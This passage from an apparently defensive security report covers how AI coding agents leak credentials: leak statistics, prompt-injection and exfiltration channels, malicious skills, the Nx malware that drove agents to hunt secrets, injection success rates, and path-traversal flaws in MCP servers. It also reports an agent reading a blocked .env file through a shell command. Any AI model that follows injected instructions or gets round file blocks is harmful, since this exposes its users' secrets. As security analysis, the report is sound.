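Scanning works well when the secret is in the prompt or the command. It works less well when a program prints its environment, because the command contains no secret and the scanner can't flag anything until the output arrives. The user at least learns that a credential needs replacing. In the NordLayer case, such a warning could have helped the engineer three weeks earlier.

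### Do coding assistants cause more leaks?

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* reported that roughly 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets, about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. This comparison does not show that using Claude Code doubles the risk.

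A difference in commit length could explain the entire gap, though whether it does is unknown. Agents can write a lot of code quickly, and if every line is equally likely to contain a secret, longer commits will contain secrets more often. GitGuardian's figures imply that an average commit has about a 1.6% chance of leaking a secret. A commit twice as long would have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.016)², or about 3.2%.

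The projects may also differ, because developers who build programs that use AI services, which require keys, are probably more likely than others to use Claude Code. Leaks of AI-service credentials rose by 81% in 2025, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Inexperienced developers may also be more likely both to use an assistant and to leave a key in their code, and they might have leaked as many secrets without the assistant.

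Other errors would make the gap look too small. Developers can use an assistant without leaving any sign of it in the commit, and those commits count towards the rate for GitHub as a whole. If assistants do cause leaks, these commits raise that baseline rate and hide part of the effect.

GitGuardian's yearly totals are some evidence against a large effect. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025 while new secrets grew by 34%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. If assistants had doubled the risk in a large share of commits, that rate should have risen unless something else lowered it. Better scanning by code hosts might have done that, so this evidence is not decisive either.

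Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that code-generation tools spread insecure habits, after finding signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the cases where a credential was written into a skill's code. But this percentage needs to be compared with the percentage for all skills. If that is also 72%, the finding is not evidence that the tools made a difference.

A better study would follow the same developers before and after they started using an assistant and count secrets per line of code in similar projects. Until someone does this, it seems fair to believe that assistants cause some leaks, but to doubt any particular figure for how many times more often secrets leak with them. The saved-command leak is the strongest example of such a leak, because Claude Code put the passwords in a file where a developer would have had no reason to write them.

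### Leaks that nobody has counted

Most of these studies examined public code because outsiders can search it, but private code is probably worse. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into the code, presumably because developers worry less about who will read that code. Secrets in privately run GitLab servers and Docker registries were also three to four times as likely to be valid. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian studied began outside repositories, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools. An agent connected to those tools can read the secrets there too.

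None of the studies shows how often an agent reads a secret in ordinary use. Apiiro's 1.1% is the share of published settings files that contained a secret, not the share of Claude Code users who have exposed one. People who publish the file by mistake may be careless in other ways, so the rate among everyone else may be lower. But developers at large companies may rarely publish the file and still handle live passwords every day. Measuring the rate would require a sample of agent sessions that includes those in which nothing went wrong. The companies that make the agents and run the models have the most sessions.

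A team can measure its own exposure more easily, because it knows its current passwords and keys and can search its transcripts and settings files for those exact values. This search does not depend on a secret's format or randomness, so it also finds the short database passwords that scanners miss. The team should run it with an ordinary program on its own computers, since asking the agent to do it would put every password into the context again.

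## How can an outsider get a file through someone else's agent?

An attacker can try to get the agent to open a particular file and send it out, rather than hoping to find one that leaked by accident. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's computer, because the agent already has the victim's permissions and regularly reads text written by strangers.

### Three conditions

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through someone else's agent. The agent can reach private data, it reads material that an outsider can influence, and it can send information out. Useful agents often meet all three. For example, an email assistant reads a private inbox that anyone can write to, and it can send replies.

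Removing any one condition stops the theft. If the agent never reads an outsider's text, it receives no hostile instructions. If it can't reach anything private, it may follow the instructions, but there is nothing to steal. If it has no way to send data out, it might still expose a password by reading it into its context, but the outsider won't receive it.

The conditions apply to the whole session, so checking each tool separately is not enough. One MCP server may supply the private data while another, from a different maker, provides a way to send it out. A password already in the context also counts as accessible private data.

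A blocklist is meant to remove the agent's access to private data. Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released to personal accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. It does not stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, so those instructions could still distort its answers.

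Closing every channel is difficult because several of them don't look like sending a file. The table lists some that researchers have used.

| Outward channel | How it carries data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent opens a web address that contains the data, and the site's owner reads it in the site's log | Google Antigravity |
| Loaded image | The agent's reply includes an image whose address contains the data, and displaying the reply sends the request | Salesforce Agentforce |
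| Message to the user | The agent emails the user, and an image in the email carries the data out when the user opens it | Microsoft Copilot Cowork |
| Web search | The agent searches for an address that contains the data | Notion |
| Approved online service | The agent uploads files to the attacker's account on a service it is allowed to use | Claude Cowork |
| Commit, comment or pull request | The agent writes the data somewhere the public can read it | GitHub's MCP server |

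A list of approved sites failed to prevent the theft in three of these cases. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, and the attack made it upload files there using the attacker's access key. A rule that checks only the destination site does not distinguish an upload to the attacker's account from one to the user's.

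### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which translated source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

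Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had permissions from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output. But the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, which it did.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but saw several problems. The billing file was not the only sensitive file in the folder, and someone might have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Blocking the whole folder would also stop people who had a legitimate reason to write there. Developers face much the same problems when they write a blocklist for an agent.

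His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file couldn't provide a capability for it.

An agent that follows an outsider's instructions is also a confused deputy, since it uses its owner's permissions to do what someone else wants. The compiler's programmer knew which file name came from the user, but a model receives its user's requests and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text. According to Willison, models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Asking the model whose permission it is using would therefore not help much. It is safer to decide, before the agent reads anything from an outsider, which files it can open.

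### Instructions hidden in ordinary material

*Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). GitHub's MCP server supplied all three conditions by itself. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, so a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

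In 2026, a crafted pull-request title took control of several coding agents that ran automatically on build servers. The agents had the repository's secrets in their environment and leaked them through the code host itself. Their job included reading new pull requests, so they read the malicious text without anyone asking them to.

In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, by putting instructions in tiny type on a web page presented as a technical guide. According to Willison, the instructions led Gemini, the model in Antigravity, to collect code and cloud credentials from the user's project. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to `.env` because it was listed in `.gitignore`, so the model read it with a shell command instead. Google listed this kind of data theft as a known issue it was working to fix.

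Anthropic's chat version of Claude had a stronger restriction on web addresses. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This was meant to stop an attacker from getting Claude to put private data in an address. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a site could offer a separate link for each letter, so the links Claude followed spelled out what it knew about the user. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. Sending data one letter at a time is slow, but practical for something as short as a password.

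Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites and added a check on the links its agent produces. The Antigravity, Claude and Salesforce attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so they prove that the theft was possible but not how often criminals try it.

### Malicious skills

A malicious skill is easier for an attacker to use in one respect, because the victim installs the hostile instructions. Li and colleagues describe a criminal campaign, ClawHavoc, on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent's skills. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

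The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated their download counts. The skills installed programs that stole SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers and access keys for AI services. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

A malicious skill can contain instructions for the agent to read a secret and send it out, or a script that steals the secret directly. Usually only the script's output, not its code, enters the model's context, so the context may contain no sign that anything is wrong. Rules for the agent's file tools don't cover the script.

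The attack may work even if the user never uses the skill. An agent loads a short description of every installed skill at the start of a session, as a guide to what is available. Instructions hidden in a description reach the model at that point.

Malicious skills seem to be a small share of the total. In Chen and colleagues' sample, about one in 205 skills leaked credentials deliberately. But a single malicious skill can do a lot of harm if many people install it, as in the July 2026 campaign that stole developers' credentials.

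The hosting platforms removed that campaign's skill within twelve hours of being notified. Copies remained in other repositories, on sites that mirrored the listing and on users' computers, because installing a skill copies its files and there is no way to recall them. A malicious skill can also write instructions into the agent's memory files, where they remain after the user deletes the skill. Anyone who has installed one should therefore check those files and rotate any secrets the skill could reach.

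Reviewing a skill before installation catches only what it contains at the time. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill accepted into a community repository after a review, and every scanner cleared it. The skill referred to an outside documentation page, which they later used to deliver harmful instructions. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a free tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published versions of it that stole secrets from the computers that installed them. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, traces the attack to an automated check of pull-request titles. The check treated part of each title as commands, so an outsider could run commands with the Nx repository's permissions. This made the check a confused deputy, although no language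 model was involved at this stage.

The repository still had an old default setting that gave automated jobs write access, so the token that the attacker's commands obtained could change the repository. The attacker used that token to run an altered version of the publishing process and steal the credential for publishing Nx on npm.

The attack lasted about five hours and twenty minutes according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, and four hours according to Strumpflohner. They seem to differ on when it ended. In Kurmi's timeline, npm removed the malicious versions after a little over four hours, and an Nx owner cut off the compromised account about an hour later. Some people became victims without choosing to install an update, because an Nx extension for code editors automatically ran the latest version of Nx to check its version number.

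The malware collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm directly. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with options meant to turn off permission prompts and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, so the attacker did not need a server to receive the data.

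GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. The agents seem to have contributed few of the secrets. Of 366 computers where the malware targeted an agent, only 95 (26%) produced the requested list.

The security company Wiz gives several reasons for this in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only the Nx folder and found about 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the malware took with the agents' help.

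The malware was already running under the victim's account, so the agents gave it no new access. They did give the attacker a more flexible search that security software might not recognise. A blocklist in the agents' settings could have interfered with that search but could not have protected the files from the malware itself.

GitHub hid the public repositories the next morning, but almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked a day later. On 28 August, attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 82,901 secrets. GitHub later cancelled most of the tokens, leaving about 5% valid. Cancelling them on the first day could have prevented much of this second leak.

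The Nx maintainers stopped using stored tokens to publish. A person must now approve each release with two-factor authentication, and automated jobs from outside contributors also need approval.

### How often do hidden instructions work?

Some recent models resist prompt injection well. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark that Anthropic reported in July. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. With up to 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

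In OpenAI's own tests in August, instructions hidden in material the agent processes had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. This rate describes attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so it is not the chance that a real product will leak data.

How often an attack succeeds depends greatly on which attacks are used. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a different Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, 4.7% of single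 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A test is therefore more useful to a user if it resembles their own use, but such a test may not exist. Of the four developers VentureBeat later compared, only Anthropic published results for repeated attempts.

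Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% gives an attacker a 3.0% chance of success within 15 attempts, 18% within 100 and 86% within 1,000. An attacker who can open bug reports automatically might make 1,000 attempts with little effort, although someone may notice them.

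Real attempts are not fully independent, so these figures are probably too high for repeated attacks on one target. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 3.0% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some tasks may be hard to attack however often someone tries. Still, the measured rate after 100 attempts is about thirteen times the single-attempt rate.

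An attacker can also try once against each of many people. If 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions and each has a 0.2% chance of following them, the attacker can expect 20 successes. So a rate that seems safe to one user can still make the attack worthwhile.

Some tests have found no successful attacks. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a test of Claude Code in auto mode commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 attempts against three recent models failed. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. But the attempts used only 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at one scenario nearly always have the same result, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, which would all fail about 5% of the time even if the true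 rate were 4%.

Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. His example is a malicious software package whose setup instructions look ordinary. An agent might follow them because installing packages is part of its normal work, and it is hard to see how auto mode would detect the danger.

Asking the user to approve each action would probably not help much. In a study that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and each was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands but still let about one in nine through. For a secret whose theft would do serious harm, removing one of the three conditions is safer than relying on the model or the user to notice the attack.

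## Why do file tools read outside the folder they were given?

A user can keep private files away from an agent by giving it a file tool that works in only one folder. Anthropic's Filesystem server, an MCP server for reading and writing files, takes a list of permitted folders when it starts. But the server usually has all of the user's file permissions, so unless a sandbox confines it, only a check in its own code keeps it inside those folders.

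In path traversal, a request gets a program to open a file outside the folder it should stay in. Web servers had this problem long before agents existed, and the fix is well known. Agent tools now have it too, partly because the author of each tool has to write the check that prevents it. MCP lets the harness send a server a list of folders to work in, called roots. But as Huang, Tang and colleagues point out in *My Credentials, Please* (2026), the standard leaves it to each server, or the program that hosts it, to enforce any limit.

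### The containment check

Suppose a tool may read only `/srv/reports`, and the same computer also has folders named `/srv/reports-private` and `/srv/keys`. A sound check has three steps.

1. Find the resolved path of both the requested file and the permitted folder, which may itself be a symbolic link. On a Mac, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a tool that resolved only the request would refuse legitimate files.
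2. Compare the two paths by whole components. A component is the name of one folder or file in the path, without the slashes.
3. Open the file that passed the check, in a way that leaves no chance to swap it for another one.

The rule for the second step is short. If the permitted folder has the components a₁ to aₖ and the requested file has the components r₁ to rₘ, the file is inside the folder when:

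m ≥ k, and rᵢ = aᵢ for every i from 1 to k

The folder `/srv/reports` has two components, `srv` and `reports`. The path `/srv/reports/june.txt` starts with the same two, so the tool may open it. In `/srv/reports-private/pay.txt`, the second component is `reports-private`, not `reports`, so the tool should not open it.

Some tools instead compare the paths as plain text and check whether the requested path starts with the permitted folder's path. If the permitted folder is `/srv/reports`, this check wrongly allows access to the sibling folder `/srv/reports-private`, because its path starts with the same text. The table compares the results of a text check on the unresolved path with those of the full check.

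| Request | Resolved path | Text comparison | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/reports/june.txt` | The same | Allows | Allows |
| `/srv/reports-private/pay.txt` | The same | Allows | Refuses |
| `/srv/reports/../keys/server.key` | `/srv/keys/server.key` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/srv/reports/latest.txt`, a link to the server key | `/srv/keys/server.key` | Allows | Refuses |

Adding a slash to the end of the permitted folder's path before comparing the text would fix the second row but not the last two, where the requested path starts with `/srv/reports/` even though the file is outside that folder.

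A file tool can read outside its folder if a file is replaced after the tool checks it. Suppose the tool checks `/srv/reports/june.txt` and finds an ordinary file. Another program could replace that file with a link to the server key before the tool opens it, and the tool would then open the key. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. To exploit it, an attacker needs some way to change the folder's contents, which an agent that can run commands may provide.

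Having the operating system enforce the limit while it opens the file is better than checking the path twice, which only shortens the time between the check and the opening. On Linux, for example, the `openat2` call can open a path relative to a given folder and fail if any part of the path leads outside it.

A tool cannot resolve a file that does not exist yet, so it has to resolve the parent folder and check that instead. This exception is easy to get wrong, and it caused one of the flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server.

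### Two flaws in the Filesystem server

*EscapeRoute* describes two flaws that Beber found in the server while working for the security company Cymulate. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw. CVE-2025-53110 came from the text comparison. The server accepted requests for a folder if its name merely started with the name of a permitted one, and would then list, read or change the files in it.

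Other people could find this mistake easily. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes finding it through a quick review of the public source code, and the blog's author reported it on 1 June 2025, two months after Beber did. In the post's example, a user who permits a finance folder named `data` unknowingly also permits `data-archived`. Archives and backups often have names like this, so the exposed folder could well be one the user left out on purpose.

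The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links. The server resolved links and raised an error when one led outside the permitted folders. But the code that caught this error also handled files that did not exist yet, and it responded to any error by checking whether the parent folder was permitted. It checked the folder containing the link instead of the folder containing the link's target. The link was in a permitted folder, so the server approved the request and followed the link.

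The link flaw was the more serious of the two, since a symbolic link can point anywhere on the disk. An attacker needed to get a link into the right place, but a software project downloaded from a stranger can contain one. The flaw also let an attacker write files, and Beber used it to create one that made macOS start a program when the user next logged in.

During the tests, Claude opened a folder that was not on the server's list of permitted folders. It noticed afterward and said that this might be a security vulnerability.

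Anthropic acknowledged Beber's report on 1 May 2025, about a month after he sent it, and released the fix on 1 July in version 2025.7.1. According to Embrace The Red, the fix came with a rewrite of large parts of the server to support roots. People on the older numbering should move to 2025.7.1, because the records differ on which older version is safe. *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists 0.6.4, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.3.

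These mistakes also occur outside MCP servers. Huang and colleagues cite advisories for a text-prefix flaw and a link-following flaw in Claude Code, so the permission rules in a harness need the same care.

### Git tools that could read other files

A user who installs a file server knows that it reads files, but a server with a narrower purpose can expose them too. Anthropic's Git server is meant to let an agent work with code repositories, yet two of its tools could show the contents of an SSH key in what looked like a list of code changes.

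The `git_init` tool created a new repository in whatever folder the request named. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, the server's other tools needed an existing repository, but this one worked on any folder the server could access. If a prompt injection got an agent to name the folder containing the user's SSH keys, `git_init` turned that folder into a repository, and the other tools could then display its files.

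Checking in those other tools that each file was inside the repository's folder would not have helped, because the files were in that folder. The server needed to check the location earlier, when the agent chose where to create the repository. The maintainers instead removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, because they intended the server only for existing repositories.

The other was `git_add`, which stages files by copying their contents into Git's own store, ready for the next commit. The tool did not check that the files were inside the repository. It passed their paths to GitPython, a Python library for using Git. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that the library function did not enforce the boundary for relative paths either. So the tool could stage a file from outside the repository, and a later request to show the staged changes would return its contents to the agent. If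 someone committed and pushed the changes, the contents would also go to the online copy of the repository.

In version 2026.1.14, `git_add` uses Git's own command-line program, which refuses paths outside the repository. Relying on an existing check is probably safer than writing a new one, provided someone confirms that the check exists. The original `git_add` also relied on someone else's code, which had no such check.

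A third flaw was in the option that restricts the Git server to one repository. The server accepted the option but did not check later requests against it, so an agent could still use other repositories on the computer. According to GitLab, version 2025.12.18 fixed this by adding the containment check. The server now follows any links in the configured repository's path and the requested path, then verifies that the requested path is inside the repository before acting on the request.

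### Capability laundering

The first two Git flaws are the main examples in Huang and colleagues' study. They call the general problem filesystem capability laundering, meaning that a tool's arguments can reach files that its stated purpose does not justify. They define a tool t as laundering capability when:

Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

Reach(t) is the set of all reads and writes that an attacker could cause by influencing the arguments of tool t. B(t; d) is the set of reads and writes that the tool's name, description and argument list justify in setup d, which includes the server's version, its launch settings and the folder it is meant to work in. Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d) means that an attacker could cause at least one read or write outside B(t; d).

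By this definition, the same read can be a flaw in one tool and normal in another. If a user installs a general file reader and permits it to open any path, reading an SSH key is not capability laundering because the user granted that access, although the key is still exposed. When `git_add` reads the same key, it does something no user would expect from a tool that stages files in a repository.

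The definition separates flaws in the server from flaws in the model. A prompt injection can influence which path the model requests, but the server controls whether the file is opened. Making the model more resistant to injection would make malicious requests rarer but would not fix the server. If the server checks paths correctly, it will reject requests for files outside the folder even if an injection completely controls what the model requests.

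The argument that selects the file doesn't have to look like a path. A server called mcp-architect took a project ID from a request and added it to the name of its storage folder without checking the result. Huang and colleagues used the ID to write a harmless file outside that folder. A reviewer who checked only arguments with "path" or "file" in their names would have missed the flaw.

Deciding what a tool's purpose justifies can be difficult. Launch settings and documented work folders are good evidence, as is an existing check, because it shows where the developer meant the limit to be. A tool's name is much weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues give the example of `read_build_log`, which might reasonably read logs in one project or anywhere on the computer.

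### How common are missing and flawed checks?

Huang and colleagues collected MCP servers from nine online registries, then kept only those they could run and whose code they could analyse.

| Stage | Servers | Share of listings |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the registries | 21,097 | 100% |
| Open source | 17,919 | 84.9% |
| Local servers selected for a trial run | 7,222 | 34.2% |
| Sorted by what their tools do | 4,806 | 22.8% |
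| Code analysis returned a result | 4,292 | 20.3% |
| Flagged for a possible flaw | 2,818 | 13.4% |

The code analysis used a language model to find places where a request could select a file, and to judge whether the code checked the selection properly. The model flagged 65.7% of the servers it analysed and produced 10,304 findings. In 36.4% of the findings, the code had no check, and in another 61.6%, it had a check that seemed possible to bypass. The remaining 2% did not fit the main categories.

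The flawed checks were of four kinds: text-prefix comparisons, unsafe handling of web addresses, symbolic links that could change after the check, and blacklist filters. A blacklist filter is a small blocklist inside the tool that rejects requests containing certain text. It might reject anything with `..` in it but still accept an absolute path to a private key. Missing checks were the largest category, so blacklist filters must account for less than 36.4% of the findings.

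A finding is a suspicious place in the code, and for most of them, nobody had yet shown that a file could get out. Some of the web-address findings do not involve local files. The count also depends on how developers organise their code, since a faulty function shared by ten tools may produce one finding, while repeating the mistake in every tool produces many. A quarter of the flagged projects accounted for 52.5% of the findings.

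The model seems able to identify flawed checks. On 297 findings that the researchers labelled by hand, it reported a flawed check 148 times, was right in 141 cases (95.3%), and missed only one. The categories are therefore fairly trustworthy, though agreement between the model and the researchers about what the code looks like is weaker evidence than a working test.

The proportions may also not hold for MCP servers in general. Of the servers that completed the trial run, 97% used Python or Node, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs. One registry supplied 84% of the successful starts. Most servers written in Go or Rust did not start, so the study provides little evidence about them.

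Python projects accounted for 53.8% of the missing checks, while Node projects accounted for between 57% and 63% of each kind of flawed check. Huang and colleagues attribute the flawed checks in Node projects to MCP's TypeScript toolkit, which has no built-in containment function, so developers write their own and get it wrong. But Node projects produced 54.3% of all the findings, so their share of the flawed checks is only slightly higher than expected. A shared function would still be useful, because a correct one could fix many servers at once.

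A server's category is not a reliable guide to whether it can handle files. Of the 4,806 servers that the researchers sorted, 2,131 appeared able to handle files, but 787 of those (37%) were not classified as file servers. A review limited to file servers would have missed these 787, though many probably just save their own notes or settings, which is harmless.

### A test with fake credentials

Huang and colleagues ran the suspect tools that seemed likely to return a file's contents, to find out which suspected flaws were real. For each tool, a language model first drafted a boundary around the folders the tool needed for its normal work. The researchers' program widened the boundary where the code showed that the tool needed other files to run. The program then put a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it, and ran three tests.

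1. It sent the hostile request without a sandbox. The reply had to contain the fake credential.
2. It sent an ordinary request with the tool in a sandbox that enforced the boundary. The request had to succeed.
3. It repeated the hostile request in the same sandbox. The reply had to leave out the credential.

The first test shows that the tool can leak a file. The second checks that the tool still works in the sandbox, because a broken tool would also leak nothing. The third checks whether the sandbox stops the leak. For `git_add`, the program ran the old version and made two calls in each test, one to stage the file and one to show the changes. Without the sandbox, the tool returned the fake credential. Inside the sandbox, the ordinary request worked and the hostile one got a permission error.

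The researchers confirmed 150 instances, each a tool paired with a particular boundary. In 136 of them, the exact text of the fake credential appeared in the first reply but not in the third. They judged the other 14 on different evidence, such as a changed file.

Huang and colleagues say the tests demonstrate that isolation by the operating system reliably enforces the boundary, but the sandbox's perfect record is a result of how they counted. An instance counted only if it passed all three tests, and passing the third meant that the sandbox had stopped the leak, so a tool that leaked the credential inside the sandbox would not be among the 150. To measure a success rate, they would have to start with every tool that leaked in the first test and worked in the second, and report how many the sandbox contained.

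The 150 instances prove that the flaw exists in many working tools, which the code analysis alone could not. They can't be used to calculate what share of the 2,818 flagged servers is vulnerable, because one server can have several vulnerable tools and the researchers tested only selected candidates.

In 144 of the 150 instances (96%), an ordinary path in the request was enough to make the tool read outside its folder. In the other six, the tool expected a structured file, such as a Word document, and the hostile path had to be inside that file.

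Flawed checks made up 61.6% of the findings in the code, but only 38 of the instances (25%) involved getting around an existing check. The two figures need not match, because they count different things and the researchers did not choose the tested tools at random. A flawed check may also still stop many requests and be harder to exploit than it looks. If so, missing checks, which are also easier to spot, are the more urgent problem.

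The weakest part of the method is how it sets the boundary around what a tool may legitimately access. Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurately their program drew this boundary, and if it is too narrow, the method counts legitimate access as a violation. The leaks they confirmed from the old `git_add` are convincing because hardly anyone would argue that staging a file justifies reading an SSH key from another folder. Violations by a tool with a vaguer purpose would be easier to dispute.

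The tests also focused on reading, so they give little evidence of how many tools can change or delete files outside their folders. The researchers found one such problem in Anthropic's Memory server, where a badly chosen storage location allowed changes to a configuration file. The maintainers accepted a fix without issuing a CVE number, so a user who follows only CVE announcements would have missed it.

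Huang and colleagues propose that each tool declare which folders it needs to read and write. The harness could show the declaration to the user before approval and then enforce it on the server. Developers would then specify B(t; d), which researchers now have to guess. A careless developer could still declare the whole disk, but the user would see that before approval.

### File-reading flaws in chatbot servers

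Path traversal can also happen in the software around a company's chatbot, without involving a model. Chainlit, an open-source framework for building chatbots, had such a flaw in versions before 2.9.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22218* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that a logged-in user could send a message element, such as an attached file, with the path of any file that the server's account could read. The server then copied that file into the user's session, where they could download it.

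The user sent the path straight to the server, without prompt injection, so neither a better model nor a rule in an agent's settings would have prevented the theft. The company running the chatbot has to install the repaired version. Running the server under an account that can read few files would also limit what can be stolen.

The severity label on such a flaw is a poor reason to delay an update, because the same flaw can be labeled both medium and high. Chainlit's flaw scores 7.1 out of 10 (high) under version 4 of the standard scoring system, but 6.5 (medium) under version 3. For the `git_add` flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) lists a version 4 score of 6.4 (medium), while GitLab lists a version 3.1 score of 8.1 (high). The files that the server's account can read are a better guide to the danger in a particular setup.

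A containment check can also stop working because of a change in the programming language it relies on. Gradio, a Python package for building quick prototypes such as chatbots, joined paths safely with the help of a Python function that reports whether a path is absolute. Python 3.13 changed the function's result for some Windows paths that start with a slash but have no drive letter. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28414* (2026), anyone could then read arbitrary files from a Gradio server on Windows, even if the developer had set up a login. Gradio 6.7 fixed this.

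Developers can guard against this by running a small version of Huang and colleagues' first test, putting a fake credential in a sibling folder and requesting it by its absolute path, with `..`, and through a link. If they repeat the test after every update to the programming language or its libraries, they will find a broken check on their own computer before it fails elsewhere.

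## How does blocking by path pattern work?

A containment check can keep a file tool inside one folder, but a project folder often contains secrets too. To keep an agent away from them, a user can write path patterns, which are text rules that use wildcards to match sets of file paths. The harness compares each path the model requests with these patterns and refuses the request if the path matches a pattern that forbids access.

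### From a requested path to a decision

A sound check has six steps.

1. The harness takes the path from the tool call. If the path is relative, the harness adds it to the agent's working folder, so a request for `.env` in `/home/ana/shop` becomes `/home/ana/shop/.env`.
2. It normalises the path, which means writing every spelling of a location in the same form. Both `./.env` and `config/../.env` become `/home/ana/shop/.env`. On Windows, Claude Code also rewrites `C:\Users\alice` as `/c/Users/alice`.
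3. It follows any symbolic links to find the resolved path. If the links form a loop, Claude Code's file tools refuse the request.
4. It compares both the requested path and the resolved path with each rule.
5. If several rules match, it applies an order of precedence.
6. It refuses the request, asks the user, or opens the file. If no rule matches, a default decides.

A rule can miss a forbidden file if the software doesn't resolve the path before comparing it with the rule. Docker's agent software checks the same list of forbidden files in two ways. One check compares the path exactly as the model wrote it, so a rule for `secrets.env` may miss `./secrets.env`. The other resolves the path first, and Docker's *Ignoring files* says only this check really enforces the list.

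When Claude Code opens an approved file, it also checks that the path still leads to the location it approved, in case someone has since replaced the file with a link.

### Wildcards and anchors

A Claude Code rule consists of a tool's name and a pattern in parentheses, such as `Read(.env)`. The patterns use `.gitignore` syntax. `*` matches any text within one folder or file name, while `**` can span several folders. So `config/*.yaml` matches `config/prod.yaml` but not `config/eu/prod.yaml`, and `config/**` matches both.

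Each pattern also has an anchor, the folder from which it starts to apply. The first characters of the pattern determine its anchor. Suppose a developer named Ana starts Claude Code in `/home/ana/shop`, the folder of an online shop she is building.

| Deny rule | Anchor | What it blocks for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(.env)` | The current folder | Any `.env` in `shop` or its subfolders |
| `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | The home folder | Everything in `/home/ana/.ssh` |
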